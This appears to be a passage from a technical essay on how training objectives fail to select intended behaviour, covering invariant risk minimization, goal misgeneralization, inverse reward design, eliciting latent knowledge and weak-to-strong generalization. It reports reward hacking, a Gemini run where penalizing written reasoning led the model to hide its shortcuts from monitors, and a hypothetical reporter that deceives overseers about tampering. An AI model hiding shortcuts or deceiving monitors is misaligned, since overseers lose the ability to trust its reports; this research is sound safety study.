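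Here f is the whole model and w is now a number that multiplies its output. If making the model slightly more or less confident would lower its loss in some environment, the slope there isn't zero, and the model is penalized.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They also colored each digit red or green. Color matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

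| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Color predicts the training labels better than shape does, so the failure is structural, like the one with surgical ink, and the penalty must be strong enough to make training accept a worse fit. Suppose a model uses only color and is 85% confident, the average of its accuracies in the two environments (80% and 90%). It is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other, so the slopes are about +0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015. A shape model that is 75% confident has a penalty of zero because its confidence matches its accuracy in both environments, but its log loss, summed over both, is higher by 0.28. The shape model therefore beats this particular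 color model once λ exceeds 0.28 / 0.015, or about 19.

Concentrating on the worst environment would not have helped, because even there color is right 80% of the time and shape only 75%.

Developers still have to divide the data into environments in which the unwanted pattern varies and the intended one doesn't. Splitting the data at random doesn't work because both halves follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting by an arbitrary variable can destroy the pattern developers want to keep. And if huskies always stand on snow in the photos from every country, the white-pixel rule is as stable as the dog rule, so IRM doesn't favor either one.

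### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models, but the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the model. They couldn't prove a version for nonlinear networks, and noted that two environments were enough in their experiments.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes when IRM succeeds. Each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. The paper assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective. Suppose the inputs are a linear mixture of the features and the model is linear. IRM then finds the best invariant model if there are more environments than environmental features. With the same number or fewer, the best solution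 to its objective uses environmental features.

Unstable cues can add up to one that looks stable. Suppose snow is a cue of strength 2 for huskies in the first country and 1 in the second, while sleds have strength 1 in the first and 2 in the second. If both cues are equally noisy, their sum has strength 3 in both countries. A classifier that uses the sum meets IRM's condition and predicts the training labels better than one that uses the dog alone. In a third country without snow or sleds, the sum does not help identify huskies. A third training environment could have revealed that the sum is unstable, but real photos contain many possible cues besides the dog, and few datasets have as many sources as there are cues.

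The result is worse for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only invariant features near the training data and all the features everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is tiny. With 1,000 environmental features, one version differs from the ideal model on fewer than 3 in 100 trillion training inputs. In an environment sufficiently different from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinary model, and if the environmental features reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

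The equal-loss argument applies here almost exactly, because the penalty compares only the environments in the training data. The result doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a strange model, and IRM's success on the colored digits suggests that it sometimes doesn't. If so, that success is partly due to the learner's inductive bias.

### Ordinary training was hard to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully done ordinary training matched the state of the art, a discouraging result for the whole field. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared nine training methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. Each dataset had several sources, and they hid one source at a time for testing. They gave every method the same number of attempts at finding good settings and repeated the whole study three times,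 training 45,900 networks in total.

On four datasets for which they list the best published results, ordinary training beat the specialized methods by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. On Office-Home, a dataset of household objects, it averaged 67.5% against 65.5%. Some of this lead came from using a larger network than earlier researchers typically had, and from better use of cropped, flipped and recolored copies of the photos. All the methods in the nine-way comparison had those advantages, which makes it fairer.

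Most of the datasets, though, don't pose the problem IRM was designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the source changes how images relate to labels only in the colored digits. In the other datasets, it mainly changes what the images look like. The study is good evidence that developers shouldn't expect much from these penalties on ordinary image collections, but weaker evidence about data with a strong, unstable shortcut.

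Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's other complaint, which applies to any penalty, is that somebody has to choose λ. The usual way is to pick the value with the best held-out score. On the colored digits, this would have favored ordinary training, at 87.4%, over IRM, at 70.8%. Choosing λ by accuracy in the test environment would work, but it uses data that the method was supposed to do without. They conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose such settings.

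IRM is now mostly a historical baseline for newer methods, such as *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026). *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reviews later benchmarks in which ordinary training was again hard to beat, and a 2024 theoretical result that no method can fundamentally outperform it under common assumptions. The penalties have also had little influence on language models. Cheng et al. (2026) point out in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that researchers designed them mainly for classifying images or tables and had not adapted them to a common, low-compute way of fine-tuning language models.

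Theory has made some progress. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, ask why penalties with the same purpose behave so differently as λ grows. In their simplest model, a feature's final influence on the prediction is

(a − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ), or zero if the numerator is negative

In this model, a is how well the feature predicts the label, γ is how much its behavior varies between environments, μ is the strength of ordinary weight decay, and m describes the shape of the loss. λ₂ and λ₄ are the strengths of two types of penalty. Suppose a = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and m = 1, and let γ be 1 for a shortcut and 0.05 for a stable feature. Raising λ₂ to 2.4 eliminates the shortcut, while the stable feature remains until λ₂ reaches 48. Raising λ₄ to 2.4 shrinks the shortcut from 0.4 to about 0.12, but raising it further never removes the shortcut completely.

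So a developer who knows γ for each feature can pick a good penalty and a safe range of strengths. But Wang and colleagues add that observations from finitely many environments can't uniquely determine these sensitivities without further assumptions about structure or causes. As with the penalty on w₂, the developer has to know something they can't learn from the training data.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

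When bad behavior is hard to detect, developers may want to penalize a visible sign of it instead. For example, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that is about to exploit a flaw in a test often mentions its plan there. Penalizing such passages would be a simple way to try to discourage the exploit.

In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

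A made-up example shows why one might expect this. Suppose that passing a test earns a reward of 1, that a shortcut always passes, and that honest work passes 60% of the time. Without a penalty, open and silent shortcuts both earn 1, and honest work earns 0.6 on average. A penalty of 0.5 for discussing a shortcut lowers the reward for open shortcuts to 0.5. Honest work then beats open shortcuts, as the developers would want. But silent shortcuts still earn 1, so concealing a shortcut now earns more than either alternative.

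Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail on the run, which was small and not part of any production model. The 61% drop was in how often hacking-related terms appeared, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end. The silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, a much smaller drop than the one in vocabulary.

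Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and in that run the model discussed shortcuts about as often throughout training. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in discussion, although it comes from a small run and one comparison. It is less clear that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote about shortcuts, and models often learn more shortcuts as training goes on.

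Monitoring became less effective over the run. Someone who read all the reasoning could have caught up to 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start, but at most 63.6% by the end. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

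## Reward functions that fit more than one goal

Google's accidental penalty rewarded behavior that nobody wanted. But an agent can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it receives in training is correct. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

### Correct rewards, wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that earns reward for visiting colored spheres in the correct order, which changes from one episode to the next. In training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

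When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of skill. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent capably followed the partner past the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though its observations included them and it would have earned more by standing still.

Reward hacking is different because the behavior earns a high reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that became better at convincing evaluators through human feedback, but no better at producing correct answers. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separates the two problems by how well the model scores on the reward function in the new setting. A model that hacks its reward scores well, while a model with a misgeneralized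 goal scores badly. This test relies on the reward function being right in the new setting, which can depend on a line of code that had no effect on the agent, as in the maze with red exit doors.

It is less clear when we can say that an agent has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization if pursuit of some reward predicts the agent's path better than a fixed set of reactions does. Shah and colleagues require that the model's behavior in the new setting fits some goal other than the intended one, and that the model could do the intended task there after a little tuning. They don't require the model to represent this other goal internally.

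Their definition also covers models trained without rewards. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, where the model had to ask for the unknown values. Given "6 + 2", Gopher asked "What's 6?"

### CoinRun

The best-known case is an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game with enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still made its way competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

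An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In a replication called *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent visibly ran on past coins it had missed. The trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at staying alive.

Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and randomizing it more often helped further. A little variety didn't always work, though. In a maze task where the cheese was originally always in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues let its position vary within a region around that corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

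"Run right" describes only part of what the agent learned, because its actor and critic learned different wrong goals from the same rewards. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the wall at the end of the level whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

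### Replications from 2026

In another of the 2021 experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They usually went for the gem, so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to matter more in their mazes. Which of the equally rewarded goals an agent learns therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

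Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one object, or one object and then another in a second stage of training, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The training objective didn't specify how to choose between two objects, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and could then predict which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

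Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned school math problems into multiple-choice questions and always made option A the correct answer in training. Every reward went to a correct answer, but a model could earn the same reward by always choosing A as by solving the problem. On 135 test questions with shuffled options, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A about 99% of the time and got about 26% right. Copies trained on shuffled options got about 67% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, but size alone didn't prevent it, since Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose A 94% of the time.

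Some of the models could still do the math. A second language model judged that, on 66% of the questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned to the correct answer and then chose a wrong option. A cruder check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the right answer, gave 19%. Both figures are well above those for the copies trained on shuffled options.

Training the affected models for another 200 steps on shuffled options repaired some of them, but two runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects. So data that would have prevented a model from learning the wrong goal may not remove that goal later.

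### How a small lead grows

Reinforcement learning may often select among behaviors that a language model already has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on B questions, which differed only in their label, fell from 40% to zero.

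They also analyzed a simplified model in which training changes only how often each policy is used. If two policies both earn the highest reward, the one that starts with the larger share extends its lead because it gets larger updates. Suppose three policies start with shares of 30%, 10% and 60%, and the first two always earn a reward of 1 while the third earns 0. By the time the third has shrunk to 1%, the first has about 95% and the second about 4%.

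The best policy under a KL penalty would instead preserve the original odds between answers with equal rewards. If the intended policy was the one that started at 10%, training on correct rewards has almost eliminated it. The model is artificial, since real training also changes the policies themselves, but it shows how a weak initial preference can become a strong one.

### Minimax regret

Rare levels that distinguish the goals won't help if an agent can do badly on them and still count as well trained. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching some cheese, which is in the top left corner in all but one of every 1,000 levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 0.999 on average. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can still count as nearly optimal if the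 share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall in average reward allowed in training.

They recommend a different objective. An agent's regret on a level is the highest expected reward anyone could get there minus what the agent gets. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

minimize over policies: max over levels of (best possible reward − policy's reward)

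An adversary picks the training levels where the agent's regret is highest. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 1 on levels where the cheese isn't in the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the mouse learns to find the cheese. An adversary that looked for low rewards instead might pick levels where walls seal off the cheese. The mouse would learn nothing from these levels because every policy earns 0 on them. Its regret on them is therefore also 0, so an adversary that looks for high regret wouldn't favor them.

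If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. This holds if the agent can observe which level it is in, developers can train on the levels that distinguish the goals, and the reward is correct on those levels.

In the corner maze, ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. All the regret-based methods produced the intended goal at 1%. The method with the strongest adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible reward on each, did so at every nonzero share tested in three environments, down to one level in 100,000.

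Developers usually don't know the best possible reward and have to estimate it. In a harder maze with keys and chests, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to rely on estimates. If no training level distinguished the goals, the adversary could succeed only if its edits could create one that did. Minimax regret makes good use of the levels that training can reach, but the equal-loss argument still applies to the rest.

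*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) instead assumes that unfamiliar situations will occur. It studies CoinRun agents that try to recognize these situations and ask an expert what to do.

### Inverse reward design

An agent could also treat its reward function as incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. The engineer never thinks of lava, so the reward function doesn't penalize it. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted, reliable only in the kind of environment the engineer had in mind.

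The reward for a path is w · φ, where φ counts the squares of each type along the path and w gives each type a weight. The engineer writes the weights w̃, but the true weights are w\*. The method assumes that engineers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β × w\* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average count of each type of square when the robot follows w̃ in training, and β is how reliable the engineer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

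P(w\* | w̃) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β × w\* · φ̃) / Z(w\*)

P(w\*) is the prior, and Z(w\*) sums the same exponential over every reward the engineer could have written. Computing Z(w\*) exactly is usually impossible because it requires planning the robot's behavior under each of those rewards, so the researchers approximate it.

Suppose the written weights are −1 for dirt and −3 for grass. In training, the robot can reach its target over ten squares of dirt or four of grass. It takes the dirt, which scores −10, because the grass would score −12. Suppose also that β is 1 and that the only other reward the engineer considered would have sent the robot over the grass. If the true weight of grass is −3, the engineer chooses the written reward with probability e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹²), or 0.88. If the true weight is −1, the probability is e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻⁴), or 0.0025. The engineer is therefore about 356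 times as likely to choose the written reward if the true weight is −3 as if it is −1.

It provides no evidence about lava. Every training path crosses zero squares of lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula, and its probability stays what it was under the prior. Now suppose the robot meets lava and can either cross two squares of it and four of dirt, or go around over ten squares of dirt:

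| Possible true weight of lava | Reward for crossing the lava | Reward for going around |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| −100 | −204 | −10 |
| +100 | 196 | −10 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally uses the first row and drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the path with the best worst-case reward. Going around the lava never earns less than −10, while crossing it could earn −204, so the robot goes around.

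Uncertainty alone isn't enough to make the robot careful. If the robot assigned 99% probability to the first row and 1% to the −100 row, crossing would earn −6 on average, so a robot that maximized its average reward would still cross.

In simple simulated worlds, the cautious robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took its reward function literally. It also did well in a harder version with no category for lava, where the reward was a function of 50 raw sensor readings per square. It did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

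The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar square that held a pot of gold. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because shifting every feature count by a constant can change which path looks safest. Using the average path in training as the reference point worked best in these tests, but the researchers expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

### Where the possible rewards come from

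Inverse reward design still needs a set of possible rewards and a prior over them, and the written reward can't supply either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums of features. They warn that the method will fail unless the prior assigns some probability to a good approximation of the true reward. For instance, if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would capture how bad lava is. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), also assumes the robot has a prior it can update.

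Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use no prior. They consider every reward that fits the evidence and choose the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. For planning, the loss is regret. In the lava example, the largest regret is 206 for going around (if lava is worth +100) and 194 for crossing (if lava is worth −100), so a robot that had to pick one route by this rule would cross the lava.

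So the meaning of "cautious" depends on whether the robot compares worst rewards or worst regrets, and on whether +100 belongs in the table. Most people would rule out +100 immediately, but only by using knowledge about lava that isn't in the written reward. Lazzati and Metelli offer the smallest worst-case loss, here 194, as a useful warning sign. It measures how little the evidence settles the decision, and a large value means developers should collect more.

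### What unlimited data would leave open

Many systems learn a reward function from people's behavior or from their comparisons of outcomes, but more data of the same kind may not show which reward function is correct. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions fit each type of data equally well, assuming unlimited data and a correct account of how people produce it.

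One type of tie comes from bonuses that cancel out. Developers can give every state s a value Φ(s) and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and γ is the discount on later rewards. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher value and pays the gain back when it leaves, so the best behavior stays the same. Watching an expert can't reveal which version is correct.

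If people compare every possible piece of behavior, and make mistakes more often when two options are close in value, their error rates show how large the differences in value are. These differences determine the reward for every transition possible in the environment. Perfectly accurate comparisons reveal less because they give only the order of the options.

These ties can cause problems when the environment changes, but they are often harmless when it stays the same, because most types of data are then enough to find an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons may not be enough, even in the same environment, when outcomes are partly random.

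Suppose driving fast gets a car to its destination 90% of the time and ends in a crash 10% of the time. If arriving is worth 10 and crashing −50, the expected reward is 9 − 5 = 4. A reward function that gives 0 for arriving and +40 for crashing has the same expected reward. If ice raises the chance of a crash to 50%, the true expected reward falls to −20, but the expected reward under the other function rises to +20.

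Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for data that reveal only expected rewards, or something that can be calculated from the values of actions. For any choice of expected rewards where the new environment behaves differently, some reward function fits all the data and produces those expected rewards. Such data include demonstrations by optimal experts and by some imperfect ones. The theorem doesn't hold if rewards depend only on the state and action, and not on where the action leads. It also covers only which reward functions fit the data, so a learner's inductive bias might still favor the right one.

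Data from several environments can remove such ties. In the driving example, only rewards of 10 for arriving and −50 for crashing fit the expected rewards on both the dry and the icy road. Earlier work proved that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments yield rewards that transfer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on these proofs with a method that needs significantly fewer demonstrations because it selects which environment an expert should demonstrate in next.

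### Small errors in a learned reward

A learned reward can also be slightly wrong on the training data, rather than fitting it as well as the correct reward does. Fluri and colleagues show that low training error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret for a policy that optimizes it.

A reward model can have a small average error on its training data and still lead to a policy with large regret. Suppose ordinary answers to a prompt should score 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. One type of worthless answer should score 0, but the model gives it 1. If this type makes up one in 1,000 of the training answers, the average error is only 0.001. But a policy that maximizes the score will give only worthless answers, so its regret will be 0.5.

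The worthless type can outscore the ordinary answers only if its error is above 0.5. If the type makes up one in a thousand answers, that adds more than 0.0005 to the average error, so an average below 0.0005 would rule this out. If it makes up one in a million, the limit is a thousand times lower. Developers who don't know how rare the worst answers are in their data can't tell which training error is safe.

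A KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model helps if it is strong enough. Suppose the reference model gives worthless answers as often as they occur in the data. The best policy under this penalty then gives them about 0.3% of the time when the penalty's coefficient β is 0.5, 13% when it is 0.1, and 96% when it is 0.05. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound of this general kind, in which the reward model's training error is multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from the data.

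Errors can also build up over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which a learned reward gives a little credit for a useful intermediate step. The best policy under that reward stays at the intermediate step and never reaches the goal. Similarly, in an experiment related to CoinRun, agents rewarded only for opening chests kept collecting keys they didn't need.

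Some errors in a learned reward are harmless, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that some even help training. The average error is therefore a poor guide to whether the reward is safe to optimize. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by the true reward of the policy trained with it. That requires a way to measure the true reward on the new policy's outputs, which are often unlike any that the human raters compared.

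## Penalties meant to favor honest answers nobody can check

Collecting more human comparisons can't correct a reward model if people can't tell which answers are right. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied how to train a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. They looked for a regularizer that would favor honest reports.

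### A diamond and a camera

The example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many plans and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some of them end with a fake diamond in the vault or a picture in front of the camera, and their predicted footage looks just as good as footage of the real diamond.

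To predict footage from a camera that somebody has tampered with, the predictor has to account for the tampering. Information that a model uses but doesn't output is its latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues would add a second output to the network, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can give reliable answers only for cases they understand, so developers would train the reporter on those and hope it generalizes to the others.

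At least two rules fit such training data. An honest reporter puts into words what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the footage.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes the diamond on camera | No | No | No |
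| Training: a thief visibly tapes a photo over the lens, then takes it | No | No | No |
| Later: tampering that no person could detect | No | No | Yes |

The two rules give the same answers in every training case, so they have the same training loss. They differ only in the last case, which developers can't use for training because a person labeling it would answer "yes".

Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people misjudge 10 of 1,000 training cases in a predictable way, the simulator can reproduce all 1,000 labels, while the honest reporter disagrees with 10. The failure is then structural, like the one with surgical ink.

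Undetectable tampering might be very rare among random plans, but the system searches for plans that look good. If a human simulator approves the results, nothing steers the search away from plans that fool people.

Better data would help, though perhaps not enough. A person who secretly tampers with the camera can correctly label footage that would fool everyone else. But a reporter could match these labels by simulating a more careful person who checks for every trick people could think of. That reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

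Christiano and colleagues therefore turned to penalties on how the reporter works. For each penalty, they tried to describe a predictor for which training would still produce a human simulator, and rejected the penalty if they found a plausible example. This standard is very strict, and the counterexamples don't show how often a penalty would fail in practice. The researchers chose it because they feared that a method tested only on current models could fail with little warning soon after models learned to outsmart people.

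### Penalizing complexity

A human simulator has to contain a model of a person's beliefs and reasoning, while an honest reporter only needs to find the relevant facts in the predictor and put them into words. Honest reporting sounds simpler, so a penalty on complexity, such as weight decay, should favor it.

A complexity penalty can fail to favor honesty when the predictor is very large. An honest reporter has to translate from the predictor's representation of the world, so its complexity depends on that representation, while a human simulator's complexity depends on people. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields instead of objects, even "diamond" may need a long translation. Suppose the simulator takes a billion bits to describe, and the translation takes 1% as many bits as the predictor. The penalty then favors honesty only if the predictor is smaller than 100 billion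 bits.

The simulator may also incur a smaller penalty than it seems. Paul Christiano pointed out in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that an AI may already need to predict people for other reasons. It could then reuse that ability to answer questions, while an honest reporter might need new machinery to translate the AI's knowledge into language.

Christiano proposed changing the learning process so that the complexity added by honest answers could be offset by savings elsewhere. Requiring honest answers to agree with human answers would narrow down the possible models of a person, so the right one would take fewer bits to specify. Suppose a model of a person takes 10,000 bits and the honest rule takes 1,000. If the required agreement rules out all but one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the possible human models, specifying the right one takes only 9,000 more bits. The total is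 still 10,000, so a complexity penalty no longer counts against the honest rule.

Evan Hubinger worked through the proposal with Christiano and described the results in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Hubinger found many problems and ways to patch some of them. Christiano also didn't think the modified algorithm had succeeded, but remained fairly optimistic that some approach could handle both label errors and the reuse of human models.

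### Penalizing computation time

A human simulator has to reason through a person's whole understanding of the situation to answer even one question. The predictor has already done its own reasoning, so an honest reporter might only have to look up the result. Developers could penalize slow reporters or limit their computation.

A large predictor is also a problem here. If it tracks 10¹³ variables, the honest reporter may have to combine a great many of them to answer a simple question. The simulator's work doesn't grow in the same way, as long as the human reasoning needed for the training cases isn't too hard.

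To favor the honest reporter, developers would need training questions that take a simulator a lot of computation but that the predictor has already answered. Asking for the contents of a well-encrypted message wouldn't work. An exact simulation of ideal human reasoning would have to try to decrypt the message, which is extremely hard, but the predictor can't decrypt it either. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a suitable dataset exists, and considered this counterexample much less damaging than the earlier ones.

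### Penalizing reliance on a model of the human

Other penalties target how a human simulator works. It feeds the predicted footage into a model of a person, and the predictor computes that footage last. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation must finish before the reporter can answer.

Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and an hour later the screen rips. An honest reporter can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. A human simulator has to wait for the rest of the footage to find out whether a person would notice anything.

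The counterexample is a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it's already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that a person will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty favors it.

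Another sign of a human simulator is that it works with many predictors, since it needs only their footage. An honest reporter depends on how one particular predictor represents diamonds, so it would produce gibberish with another. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

A simulator could avoid this penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsensical answers if it's the wrong one. To check, it would have to store a description of the right predictor. That takes little space if the description is short, as it would be for a predictor that applies a few physical laws to a vast number of atoms.

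### Penalizing inconsistency

Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across cases. If two cases are nearly identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a human simulator will report tampering only in the obvious case. People could notice this pattern even if each answer looked reasonable on its own.

The counterexample is a reporter that gives false but mutually consistent answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a set of answers always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would establish the truth. Finding one might be hard, because the reporter would have to anticipate the other cases that people might compare. But the difficulty depends mostly on the checks people can carry out, so for a large enough predictor, finding consistent false answers might still take less work than translating honestly. They admit that this argument is far from conclusive.

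The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a contest for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* includes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. If the footage is identical but the diamond is safe in one case and gone in the other, a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while an honest reporter gives different answers. But a reporter that responded to some irrelevant hidden fact would also give different answers, so the reward doesn't single out honesty.

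In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%. The penalties make a human simulator's task harder, and some might work on the predictors that training produces in practice. The counterexamples don't show whether any would, because nobody trained the networks they describe.

### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to run experiments on a related problem. At OpenAI, they used a small language model in place of human supervisors and a larger one in place of an AI that knows more than people do. The procedure has three steps:

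1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune the large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do.

The student might copy its supervisor's mistakes, as a human simulator would, or it might give better answers based on what it learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues measured the outcome by the performance gap recovered:

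PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copied every one of the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, would have a PGR of zero.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. When the models had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%. This result was discouraging because the task is the most like training a real reward model.

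### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for trusting its own opinion:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, a version of log loss whose labels can be probabilities. For a yes-or-no question x, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes", f_w(x) is the supervisor's, and f̂(x) is f(x) rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

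The formula is equivalent to training on a mixed label, (1 − α) × f_w(x) + α × f̂(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, while the student gives it 0.9, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 0.3. With α at 0.75, the label becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep answering "yes".

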